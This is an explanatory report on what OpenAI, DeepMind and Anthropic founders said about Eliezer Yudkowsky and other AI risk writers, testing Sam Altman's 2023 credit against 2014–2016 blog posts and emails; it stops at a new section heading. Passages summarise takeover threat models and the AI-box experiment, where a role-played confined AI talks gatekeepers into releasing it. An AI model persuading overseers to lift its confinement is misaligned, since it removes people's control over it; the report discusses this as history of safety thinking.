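# What the founders of leading AI labs have said about the influence of AI risk writers on them, and how far it can be believed

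## Who are the AI risk writers, and which lab founders have credited them?

Several founders of leading AI companies have said that writers on superintelligent machines helped lead them to that work. In the best-known case, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Yudkowsky, however, has warned for some twenty years that such AI would end in disaster. Elon Musk, the founders of the London lab DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have also talked about what influenced them. In this report, a statement of credit is a lab leader's claim that a person, book or event influenced his or her work.

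The dates and names matter when judging these statements. Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible until about 2002, and he belonged to two overlapping movements with rather different hopes. A founder who thanks him may be thanking him for anything from supplying the idea to knowing an investor.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Nobody has fixed exactly where that line lies, and some prominent computer scientists hold that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have already crossed it, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

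In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and a colleague were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title was too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used the term in a 1997 article, but Goertzel learned of it only years later. Goertzel later directed research at Yudkowsky's institute.

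Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. The standard argument that AGI would lead to it goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would then design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

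Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, popularized the name "the Singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the name because old models of the world would stop working at that point. He named human extinction as one possible result, and not necessarily the most frightening. But he thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, since a country that banned the research would only leave it to a rival.

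"Singularity" also has a looser sense. In the 1950s John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, apparently meaning ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) gives both definitions, one about accelerating technology and one about the existence of a greater-than-human mind.

### Two movements and one institute

The Singularity movement was a loose group of futurists who expected machine intelligence to transform the world soon and mostly welcomed it. In the 1990s some of them argued on the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for people who wanted technology to lift the limits of human life. In December 1996 one member announced that there would be no Singularity, and that a good posthuman future would take critical thinking and hard work. Yudkowsky replied indignantly in *Re: Singularity-worship*. The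 movement's best-known author, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, reached far more people with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he argued that exponential growth in computing would make machines more intelligent than humans within decades.

The rationalist community formed later around Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. He wrote many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and in February 2009 he used them to launch LessWrong, the website that became the community's home. His Harry Potter fan fiction, which he serialised from 2010, drew many more readers. In a 2025 New York Times profile, which DT Next ran as *DoomsdAI*, Kevin Roose writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that the story inspired their choice of career.

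Outsiders have confused the two groups. The science journalist John Horgan admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

The mistake is easy to make, because one small nonprofit served both groups. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel matched donations to it of up to $100,000 over the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisors in February 2006. In May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a conference it started with Kurzweil and Thiel, at Stanford University. It held one Summit a year until 2012, then sold the series to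 Singularity University and in January 2013 renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone drawn to a Summit by Kurzweil's optimism could therefore meet Yudkowsky or Thiel there. The Institute also recruited people through LessWrong.

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, brought the worry about superintelligence to more readers with *Superintelligence* (2014). Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, summarizes the book's argument in two steps: a machine with intelligence like ours would soon design smarter successors until their abilities far exceeded ours, and there is no special reason to expect the resulting machines to share our goals. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014.

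### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Sites*, a message to the Extropian list, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, advertised a web page that included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) credited an influence of his own, Vinge. He wrote that he had borrowed one of Vinge's books from the library and that, when he read a sentence on page 47, he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

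In the same 1998 message he already granted that superintelligent beings, though he was sure they would be ethical, might take people apart for spare atoms. He wanted to go ahead anyway, and wrote that his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities were anywhere between 0% and 90%.

His reasoning, as he later reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), borrowed from decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and suppose that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of an action *a* is then

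*p* × U(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0,

so the possibility of meaninglessness never changes which action comes out best. One should act as if life has meaning. Since humans have failed to find out what that meaning is, one should build a superintelligence that can. Anyone who objected that it would wipe out humanity was claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, and in the latter case had no ground for objecting.

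Yudkowsky later found more flaws in this argument than he cared to count. The main one was the assumption that any logic able to compel an arbitrary mind must coincide with what people mean by "right". He also warned readers not to trust his memory of the argument. His memory is probably more reliable on this point than he suggested, because the 1998 message, written at the time, contains the same either-or argument that the Singularity is the sane course whether or not life has meaning.

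In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", one able to redesign itself into something smarter, by 2010 and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise destroy humanity first. He called for open-source code, a commercial AI industry built on programming tools, and a nonprofit to coordinate the effort. He wrote that the easiest path needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", and he was prepared to move the work to Australia or even China if American law became too inconvenient. In this document, he set out to recruit the technology industry to build superintelligence, though that does not mean any future lab founder read it.

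Malo Bourgon, chief executive of MIRI, wrote in January 2024 that the Institute's founders aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out design features to make an AI benevolent, which would hardly have been needed if intelligence brought benevolence with it, but Yudkowsky still meant to go ahead with building AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals, saw that they would have been fatal to the extent that they were coherent at all, and decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. Bourgon says the Institute turned to the safety problem around 2003.

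Even then Yudkowsky did not call on the world to stop developing AI. He still planned to build a superintelligence, but only once he knew how to make it safe. In 2007 the Institute still included developing a "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI in its official mission, and it backed an AGI software project under Goertzel.

A reader objected to this position in the comments on the 2008 essay. The reader argued that solving safety before building anything was risky because it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful party would probably not be first. This was evidently Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, since a commenter further down answered the point by addressing him by name.

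Yudkowsky and his colleagues did not make a worldwide halt their main demand until much later. MIRI adopted that aim in 2023, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. DeepMind and OpenAI were both founded before this change, when a reader of Yudkowsky would have learned that superintelligence was possible, that it mattered more than anything else, and that careful people should be the ones to build it. A founder could take that as a reason to start a lab without misreading him very badly.

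### What a founder may be crediting

The founders' ties to these people and events are of quite different kinds.

| Founder | Lab and founding year | Person, book or event in the founder's story |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, 2015 | Yudkowsky |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI, 2015 (co-founder); xAI, 2023 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; has also cited Yudkowsky's ideas |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind, 2010 | Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* |
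| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind, 2010 | The meeting with Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, 2021 | The Singularity Institute's ideas, which he knew by 2011 and doubted |

The evidence on Amodei is a phone call in May 2011 about whether the Institute deserved support, which shows that he knew its ideas but not that he followed them. In the paraphrased record that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Amodei says the Institute's talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI is so vague that the concepts might not apply to what actually happens. On the same call, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who became one of the Institute's donors, credits it as the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

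A founder may be crediting someone for the belief that AGI is possible and may come soon, as Legg does with Kurzweil. Legg told Will Henshall of TIME in 2023 that he had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, and had come away with a forecast he never changed, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took it seriously enough to start a doctorate in AI in 2003. Part of this can be checked, since he gave the same forecast in a LessWrong interview in 2011.

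Introductions and money are more tangible than intellectual influence, and a founder can accept them from someone whose theories he thinks are wrong. Roose writes in the profile carried by DT Next that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel in 2010 and that Thiel became the company's first major investor. Legg's lab may therefore have got its founding idea from Kurzweil and its early money from Yudkowsky's circle.

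A writer's influence on the decision to start a lab is harder to pin down, because it depends on what the founder was thinking. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". A writer's warnings can help bring about a lab that he deplores, because someone persuaded that AGI is coming and is dangerous may decide that he had better build it before somebody careless does.

Finally, Altman credited Yudkowsky in 2023 with speeding up AI progress overall. This is a claim about the whole field, and it depends on how quickly AI would have advanced had Yudkowsky never written. Altman can report his own motives with some authority, but on that question he is one informed observer among many.

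## What did Sam Altman say about Eliezer Yudkowsky, and what did he mean?

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO [in my opinion] done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had certainly "got many of us interested in AGI" and had "helped deepmind get funded" when the subject was "extremely outside the overton window", that is, beyond what respectable people would discuss. He added that Yudkowsky "was critical in the decision to start openai, etc." Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023), a newsletter item from later that month, reproduces the text.

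Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this work. The quotation comes from a March 2023 Bloomberg newsletter, which a blogger reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023).

Altman marked his superlative as opinion but introduced his examples with "certainly", so he was apparently surer of the examples than of the overall claim. He could speak from experience about his own interest in AGI, if he meant to include himself in "us", but he knew about DeepMind's funding only as an outsider. Journalists have since confirmed the introduction to Thiel, whose firm, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), then invested £1.4 million.

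Altman helped decide to start OpenAI, but so did several other people, and he did not say whose mind Yudkowsky had changed. It may have been Musk's, since the Bloomberg reporter wrote that Yudkowsky helped convince Musk to take the danger of AI seriously. If Altman meant Musk, his sentence could be true even if Yudkowsky's writing never influenced Altman himself.

### Why a peace prize?

A peace prize for hastening AGI makes no sense to someone who expects AGI to kill everybody. Altman based the idea on his view about timing, which he defended at greater length later that month in an essay for OpenAI, "Planning for AGI and beyond".

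The view depends on "timelines", meaning how long it will take to reach AGI, and "takeoff", the period between the first AGI and its far more powerful successors, which could last years or days. Timelines could be short or long and takeoff slow or fast, and Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He argued that a slow takeoff would give people time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment. Reaching AGI sooner would make a slow takeoff more likely, partly because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly turn to AI. If AGI arrived late, when chips were plentiful, its makers could scale it up almost at once.

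Two writers with no connection to OpenAI tried to put this case as well as they could in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither was fully persuaded by it. They conceded that a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, if people could choose it. The case for haste therefore depends on an early start making takeoff slower. They thought it might, partly because in 2023 only a handful of labs, all of them Western, were at the frontier, and most of them acknowledged the danger, so agreement among them would be easier then than later. The case also depends on a month during takeoff being worth more than a month before it. They thought it might be, because researchers would have powerful systems to experiment on and governments tend to regulate what they can already see.

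One reader objected in the comments that companies cannot choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. The same reader then made up some numbers to show why a company might speed up anyway. Suppose that takeoff can be fast and making AI safe is hard. Humanity then survives with probability 1% if companies hold back and 0% if they accelerate. Suppose instead that stocks of unused computing power matter a great deal and the safety problem is merely tricky. Then survival rises from 5% to 50% if companies accelerate. Let *q* be the probability of the first, harsher world. Accelerating gives the better odds when

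50(1 − *q*) > *q* + 5(1 − *q*),

which holds whenever *q* is below 45/46, or about 98%. On these figures only someone nearly certain of the harsher world should want companies to hold back. Yudkowsky is about that certain, since he told Roose, in the profile that DT Next ran, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. The jump from 5% to 50% does nearly all the work in the calculation, however, and the reader offered no evidence for it.

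Altman could mean "accelerate" as a compliment, even though to Yudkowsky it was close to the worst thing anyone could say about his life's work. Most of the disagreement over the remark's tone comes from this difference.

Altman's later conduct casts some doubt on how firmly he held the view. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise as much as $7 trillion to build more AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with a worry about too much computing power lying ready. But he held the view in early 2023 and repeated it to the podcaster Lex Fridman that March. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman*, which contains notes on the interview, reports him saying that OpenAI had "optimized the company to have maximum impact in that world".

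### The winter after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a little over two months before the post. In December Altman tweeted that there would be "scary moments" on the way to AGI but that the benefits would be worth it. On 5 December, in a short Twitter exchange with Altman, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, they had never met, and that he was curious "what other heroes you must have in mind". Altman had evidently said, seriously or not, something that placed Yudkowsky among his heroes.

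In a January 2023 interview, Altman was rude about people like Yudkowsky but agreed with them within a few minutes. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they intend when they describe what AGI will be like. He also said that the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us" and that he wanted much more work on safety. The person who posted the extracts on LessWrong complained that Altman was "inventing a guy to be mad at", since serious safety writers did not imagine an AI waking up and deciding to be evil.

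Yudkowsky was by then in open despair. In 2022 he had announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity would not solve the problem or even try very hard. Some people took this for an April Fools' joke. In late February 2023 he said on the Bankless podcast that after OpenAI's creation he had cried alone at night, thinking that this was what humanity had chosen to do.

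Days later Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, Musk's former partner. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes the picture as poorly lit and the two men as an unlikely pair. Smoking Robot questioned whether it was real and concluded that Altman had "fired back" at Yudkowsky for the podcast. That may explain the selfie, but it cannot explain Altman's remark of 3 February, which came before the podcast. If Altman was hitting back at anything in that remark, it was Yudkowsky's older and more general hostility to OpenAI.

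### Thanks, a barb or a bid for goodwill

The best evidence that Altman meant his thanks is that he made a similar claim soon afterwards without joking. Cade Metz of The New York Times interviewed him for a profile that appeared on 31 March 2023. *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Metz reports Altman's belief that effective altruists had played an important part in the rise of AI by alerting the industry to its dangers. (Effective altruism is a charitable movement that overlaps heavily with the rationalist community.) Altman added that they exaggerate those dangers. This claim is more measured and concerns a whole movement rather than one man, but it shares the idea that people who warned about AI helped bring the industry about. Altman was speaking to a reporter who was writing a critical piece, and he had little reason to tease anybody.

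The Bloomberg reporter thought the post "certainly seemed like rubbing salt in a wound". On that reading, Altman was trolling Yudkowsky by telling him that his efforts to prevent what he feared most had brought it closer. This is easy to believe because Altman had needled safety thinkers in the January interview, only weeks before. He also put "accelerate" in the first line knowing what Yudkowsky thought of faster progress.

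Even if Altman meant the remark as a barb, he may have believed every word, since it would hurt only if it were true. Safety-minded people had already been making the same charge against themselves. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that concern about AI catastrophe had helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and had sped up the field. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right. People who are teasing tend to exaggerate, and here the exaggeration would be in "more than anyone else" and the Nobel Prize, not in DeepMind's funding, which did happen.

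Altman may instead have wanted to please people who worried about AI. OpenAI had good reason to want them on its side, since many of the young researchers it might hire had grown up reading Yudkowsky. Altman did court such people that month. He showed a draft of "Planning for AGI and beyond" to at least one outside critic from the AI safety community, who wrote afterwards that Altman had reworded some passages to leave room for other views but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his own.

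Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is among the most widely read in the rationalist community, saw the danger of being courted. In his essay on OpenAI's plan, he imagined somebody warning him about "a guy named Sam" who ran a huge company that claimed to be saving the world, and whom he was predisposed to like because Sam had "said nice things about your blog". Alexander was thinking of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruist causes whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed a few months earlier, and he wondered whether he was about to make the same mistake with Altman.

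A wish for goodwill doesn't explain this post well, though. Altman thanked Yudkowsky for speeding up AI rather than for raising the alarm about it, and the people whose goodwill he might have wanted regarded that speedup as a disaster. The most likely explanation is that Altman believed what he wrote and also enjoyed how it would sound to Yudkowsky.

### What Yudkowsky answered and what others made of it

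Yudkowsky told the Bloomberg reporter that he could not know whether Altman was trolling him. Altman declined to comment. Yudkowsky neither accepted nor denied having helped to start OpenAI, and his silence on that point does not mean he agreed. He was not present when the founders made their decision, so he would have had to rely on them to learn their reasons.

Yudkowsky's opinion of OpenAI has not softened. When Roose asked him in 2025 whether he was rooting for any AI companies, Yudkowsky described the whole industry as "crazed mad scientists". He called OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and said some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but he wanted the law to treat all the companies the same way.

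About a month after Altman's post, Alexander published an essay agreeing that OpenAI had sped up AI development, which he thought was a calamity. By his account, the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted. If they hadn't, researchers had lost twelve of their twenty years for learning to control it. He compared OpenAI's essay to a fine statement on climate change from ExxonMobil that promised to act once the climate became a real threat. He also did not think the record of other AI labs showed that moving fast secures a lead, since rivals had soon caught up with each lab that pulled ahead.

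Alexander also told the story of OpenAI's founding differently. In the early 2010s, he wrote, the people worried about AI wanted above all to avoid a race, which meant letting DeepMind work slowly and without hype. Then Musk founded OpenAI and "murdered that plan". Alexander thought OpenAI had never properly explained why. Altman says Yudkowsky helped bring about OpenAI's founding, while Alexander, one of the best-informed writers in Yudkowsky's circle, says it wrecked the safety movement's plan. Both can be true if Musk took the circle's warning about AI but ignored its advice. Still, Altman and the members of that circle each had an interest in telling the story their own way.

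Over time, writers came to quote the remark as praise. By 2025 Roose was using it to show how important Yudkowsky is. He quotes "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and mentions the Nobel Prize, but leaves out the claim about speeding up AGI. *The end is nigh*, in The Spectator, likewise treats the phrase as a reason to listen to Yudkowsky's warnings of catastrophe. Readers who know the remark only from such articles will take it as a tribute. But Altman also held Yudkowsky responsible for bringing on what he feared, and neither writer says that Altman may have been teasing him.

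### Altman's distance from the safety movement

Altman kept talking about catastrophe after the post. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over 'potentially scary' A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023), published in Fortune on 19 February 2023, covered his latest worries about how people of the future would view his generation. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) contrasted it with an open letter from two months earlier, signed by Musk, that called for a six-month halt to the most advanced systems. Altman was willing to say that AI might kill everyone, but the statement he signed included no call to stop building it.

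Altman's emphasis has since shifted. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an AI deliberately taking over. Yudkowsky's argument centres on deliberate takeover. In 2026 Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not fit much of the AI safety movement.

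That year Altman also had a personal reason to want calmer talk about AI. A criminal complaint accuses a 20-year-old man of attacking Altman's house with a Molotov cocktail, then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to kill the people inside. Altman asked the public to lower the temperature. The columnist who reported this in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* called the violence terrifying and wrong, but also asked who had raised the temperature.

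Altman was already cool towards Yudkowsky's movement in January 2023. His comment in an interview that month about what safety thinkers reveal about themselves was hardly warmer than his 2026 comment about vibes. He seems to have thought throughout that these writers were right to take AGI seriously before almost anyone else did, but wrong about what it would be like. He could therefore owe his interest in AGI to Yudkowsky while rejecting his conclusions. If anything, Altman's lack of sympathy for the movement makes the credit he gave a little more believable, since he was not praising his own side.

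### How far his word can carry the claim

People who have worked with Altman have publicly doubted his honesty, which matters when interpreting a remark whose meaning depends on what he was thinking. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Fortune (2025) describes the board's complaint as one about communication, and notes that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, was among those who voted to dismiss him.

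Many people at the time assumed that the board had fired Altman out of fear about AI safety. After Sutskever gave sworn testimony, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly digest of AI news, concluded in *AI #141* that this was almost entirely wrong. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, thought the problem was Altman's dishonesty and the way he managed people. That matters here because it means the dispute was not part of the quarrel between AI optimists and pessimists. Some of the people who called him dishonest had worked with him for years and were building the same technology.

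Altman has answered mostly in general terms. "Looking back, I certainly wish I had done things differently", he said in a statement quoted in another Fortune article (2025), adding that he hoped he had become a better and more thoughtful leader. He did not concede that he had deceived anyone. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review the affair, concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

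Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a narrower complaint in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he praised most of a company post on safety but said the company was rewriting the history of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "in a concerning way". He was not criticizing Altman personally, but he was objecting that OpenAI had changed its account of the past to suit its current argument. The complaint is relevant here because Altman's post also gives an account of OpenAI's past, in which the company is an unintended result of the work of Yudkowsky, its fierce critic.

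*What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Altman for answering specific interview questions with "vague generalities and value statements". That complaint hardly fits Altman's 2023 post, which names a person, two companies and a decision. Because the post is specific, much of it can be checked without trusting him. The DeepMind claim rests on other people's reporting, so it doesn't depend on his honesty. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is an opinion, and Altman's honesty affects only whether he held it.

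The doubts about Altman's candour most weaken his claim that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start openai". He wrote it more than seven years after the event, to an audience he had reasons both to charm and to provoke, and only he has direct knowledge of his motives. He had, however, explained himself at the time, in a May 2015 email to Musk preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that he doubted humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

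## Do the records of OpenAI's founding bear Altman out?

In his May 2015 email to Musk, the only reason Altman gave for starting a lab was Google. He did not mention Yudkowsky there, in the other 2015 emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, or in his 2014 and 2015 blog posts about AI. The records do contain weaker signs of influence. Altman recommended Bostrom's book, thanked the head of Yudkowsky's institute for reading his drafts, and pointed his readers to a thought experiment Yudkowsky had made famous.

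### Altman's blog before OpenAI

Altman's post *AI*, which his biographer Keach Hagey dates to February 2014, describes a friend who asked at lunch which technology trend he was probably ignoring. Altman answered artificial intelligence. He warned that AI "likely won't work", as one can say of any new technology, but he thought most people were far too pessimistic. If AGI did work, he wrote, it would be "the biggest development in technology ever".

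Altman cited Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and believed that all learning comes from a single algorithm. He also quoted Nick Sivo, with whom he had founded his first company. Sivo compared modelling the brain from its neurons to reverse-engineering an Intel processor when all you know is how a transistor works. Altman's biggest question was how a program could ever decide what it wanted to do. He came closest to worrying when he wondered whether people should want machines that were conscious in that sense. He wrote nothing about superintelligence, loss of control or extinction.

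Altman probably did not believe Yudkowsky's warnings by then, since if he had, he would hardly have told the public that AGI might work without adding that it might kill everybody. He could still have learned from Yudkowsky's circle that AGI was worth taking seriously, which is the first thing he credited Yudkowsky with in 2023. But he could also have got that idea at Stanford. A year later he recalled his time as a student in its AI lab, and an undergraduate adviser who had become excited about machine intelligence again because of brain research.

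By 2015 Altman's tone had changed completely. In *Technology predictions*, he listed famous failed forecasts, such as Lord Kelvin's that X-rays were a hoax, and ended with "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "Many otherwise smart people, 2015". In a two-part post, "Machine intelligence", he wrote that developing superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, a reader's repost of both parts, ranks them among the clearest explanations of the danger by anyone at an AGI company.

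Altman argued that a machine need not be evil to kill everyone. It might be indifferent to people and use up resources they needed while pursuing some other goal, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He also thought that survival would be useful to a program with almost any goal, and that with software able to improve itself, progress could look slow for years and then "all of a sudden go vertical". One of his favourite explanations for why no alien civilisations are visible was that living things always end up building machines that wipe them out.

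Yudkowsky had been making most of these arguments for years. In a 2008 book chapter he wrote that an AI would neither hate you nor love you, but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else. Altman, though, named a different source, calling Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". The book came out in the summer of 2014, between the calm post and the alarmed ones, which fits with it having influenced him. It discusses and draws on Yudkowsky's work, so Altman could have absorbed many of Yudkowsky's ideas without reading him.

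In the second part Altman asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman AI. He wanted them to watch for groups making progress, keep advanced work on computers with no network connection, and require a human decision before software could improve itself again. He doubted that such rules would stop anything except accidents, since "humans will always be the weak link", and he referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". Yudkowsky staged the best known of these in 2002. He played a confined AI in text conversations with two volunteers, one after the other, and persuaded both to let him out, though each had resolved not to. This is the only place in the posts where Altman drew on something Yudkowsky had done, and he did not name him.

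Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, and Amodei, who had complained in 2011 that the institute's concepts were vague and whom Altman thanked most warmly. The acknowledgement to Muehlhauser is the strongest documented link between Altman and Yudkowsky's institute before OpenAI existed. It shows that the two were in contact, but not that Muehlhauser shaped Altman's ideas.

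Neither part of the post proposes a lab. Altman came closer to proposing one in a slightly earlier post, "The Software Revolution". He thought that a few hundred people in an office building might be able to develop an AI that could end human life, and that trying to stop technological progress was hopeless. He wanted to keep the good side's technology ahead of everyone else's, and suggested that "maybe we can make a good AI that stops the bad one". In the regulation post he likewise wanted the law to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much would depend on the first superhuman AI.

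Like Altman, Yudkowsky still wanted careful people to build superintelligence, but only once they knew how to make it safe, a condition Altman did not attach.

### The emails to Musk

Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which funds and coaches startups. In his email of 25 May 2015 he asked Musk whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought they could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, give the technology to the world through a nonprofit, and still pay the researchers as a startup would if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

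Altman began that email by considering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, which would be an odd question for someone who didn't already think AI was dangerous. His argument for a rival to Google therefore depended on the danger that the risk writers had warned about. He concluded that nobody could prevent AI, so a better developer should build it first. Vinge had reasoned in much the same way in 1993.

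A month later Altman wrote that the lab's mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. He called this "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest" and wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He proposed five people to govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy. He did not propose Bostrom, Yudkowsky or anyone else who had written about AI risk professionally. He also told Musk that a letter they had discussed, calling for regulation, should wait until the lab was under way. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

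More of these emails came out in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises one from October 2015 in which Altman suggested a Safety Board to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. In November he offered to add a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk suggested calling the lab "Freemind", to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's wish to hold all the power. On 11 December, the day OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers".

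The founders feared an AI controlled by a single company, and their remedy was to spread the technology widely. In their drafts of the announcement's opening, Musk and Altman both described AI as an extension of individual human wills. Yudkowsky would have thought this missed the point, because if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, giving one to everybody only causes more accidents.

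Scott Alexander raised that objection within a week of the launch in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on Slate Star Codex, his blog at the time. In his parable, anybody can build a cheap atomic bomb, but a builder who makes a mistake sets it off and destroys the hemisphere. The world's elites, pleased that no country can monopolise such a weapon, send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

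On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the archive emailed Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered the same morning. He accepted that if AI took off very fast, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help some unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

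OpenAI's founders did engage with the rationalist community's arguments, and even accepted part of one, but the lab was already three weeks old by then, so the exchange doesn't show why they started it.

| Document | Date | Yudkowsky, Bostrom or LessWrong? | Reason for building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's post "AI" | February 2014 | No mention | AGI might work and would matter more than any other technology |
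| "The Software Revolution" | 2015 | No mention | A good AI might stop a bad one |
| "Machine intelligence", parts 1 and 2 | 2015 | Altman recommends Bostrom's book, alludes to Yudkowsky's box experiment and thanks MIRI's head | None; he asks for regulation |
| Altman's emails to Musk | May–June 2015 | No mention | AI is coming anyway, so someone other than Google should build it first |
| Altman–Musk emails | October–December 2015 | No mention in the published texts and summaries | Spread AI widely and compete with DeepMind |
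| Email that Musk forwarded | January 2016 | Link to Alexander's essay | None; the sender attacks the plan to be open |

### The route through Peter Thiel

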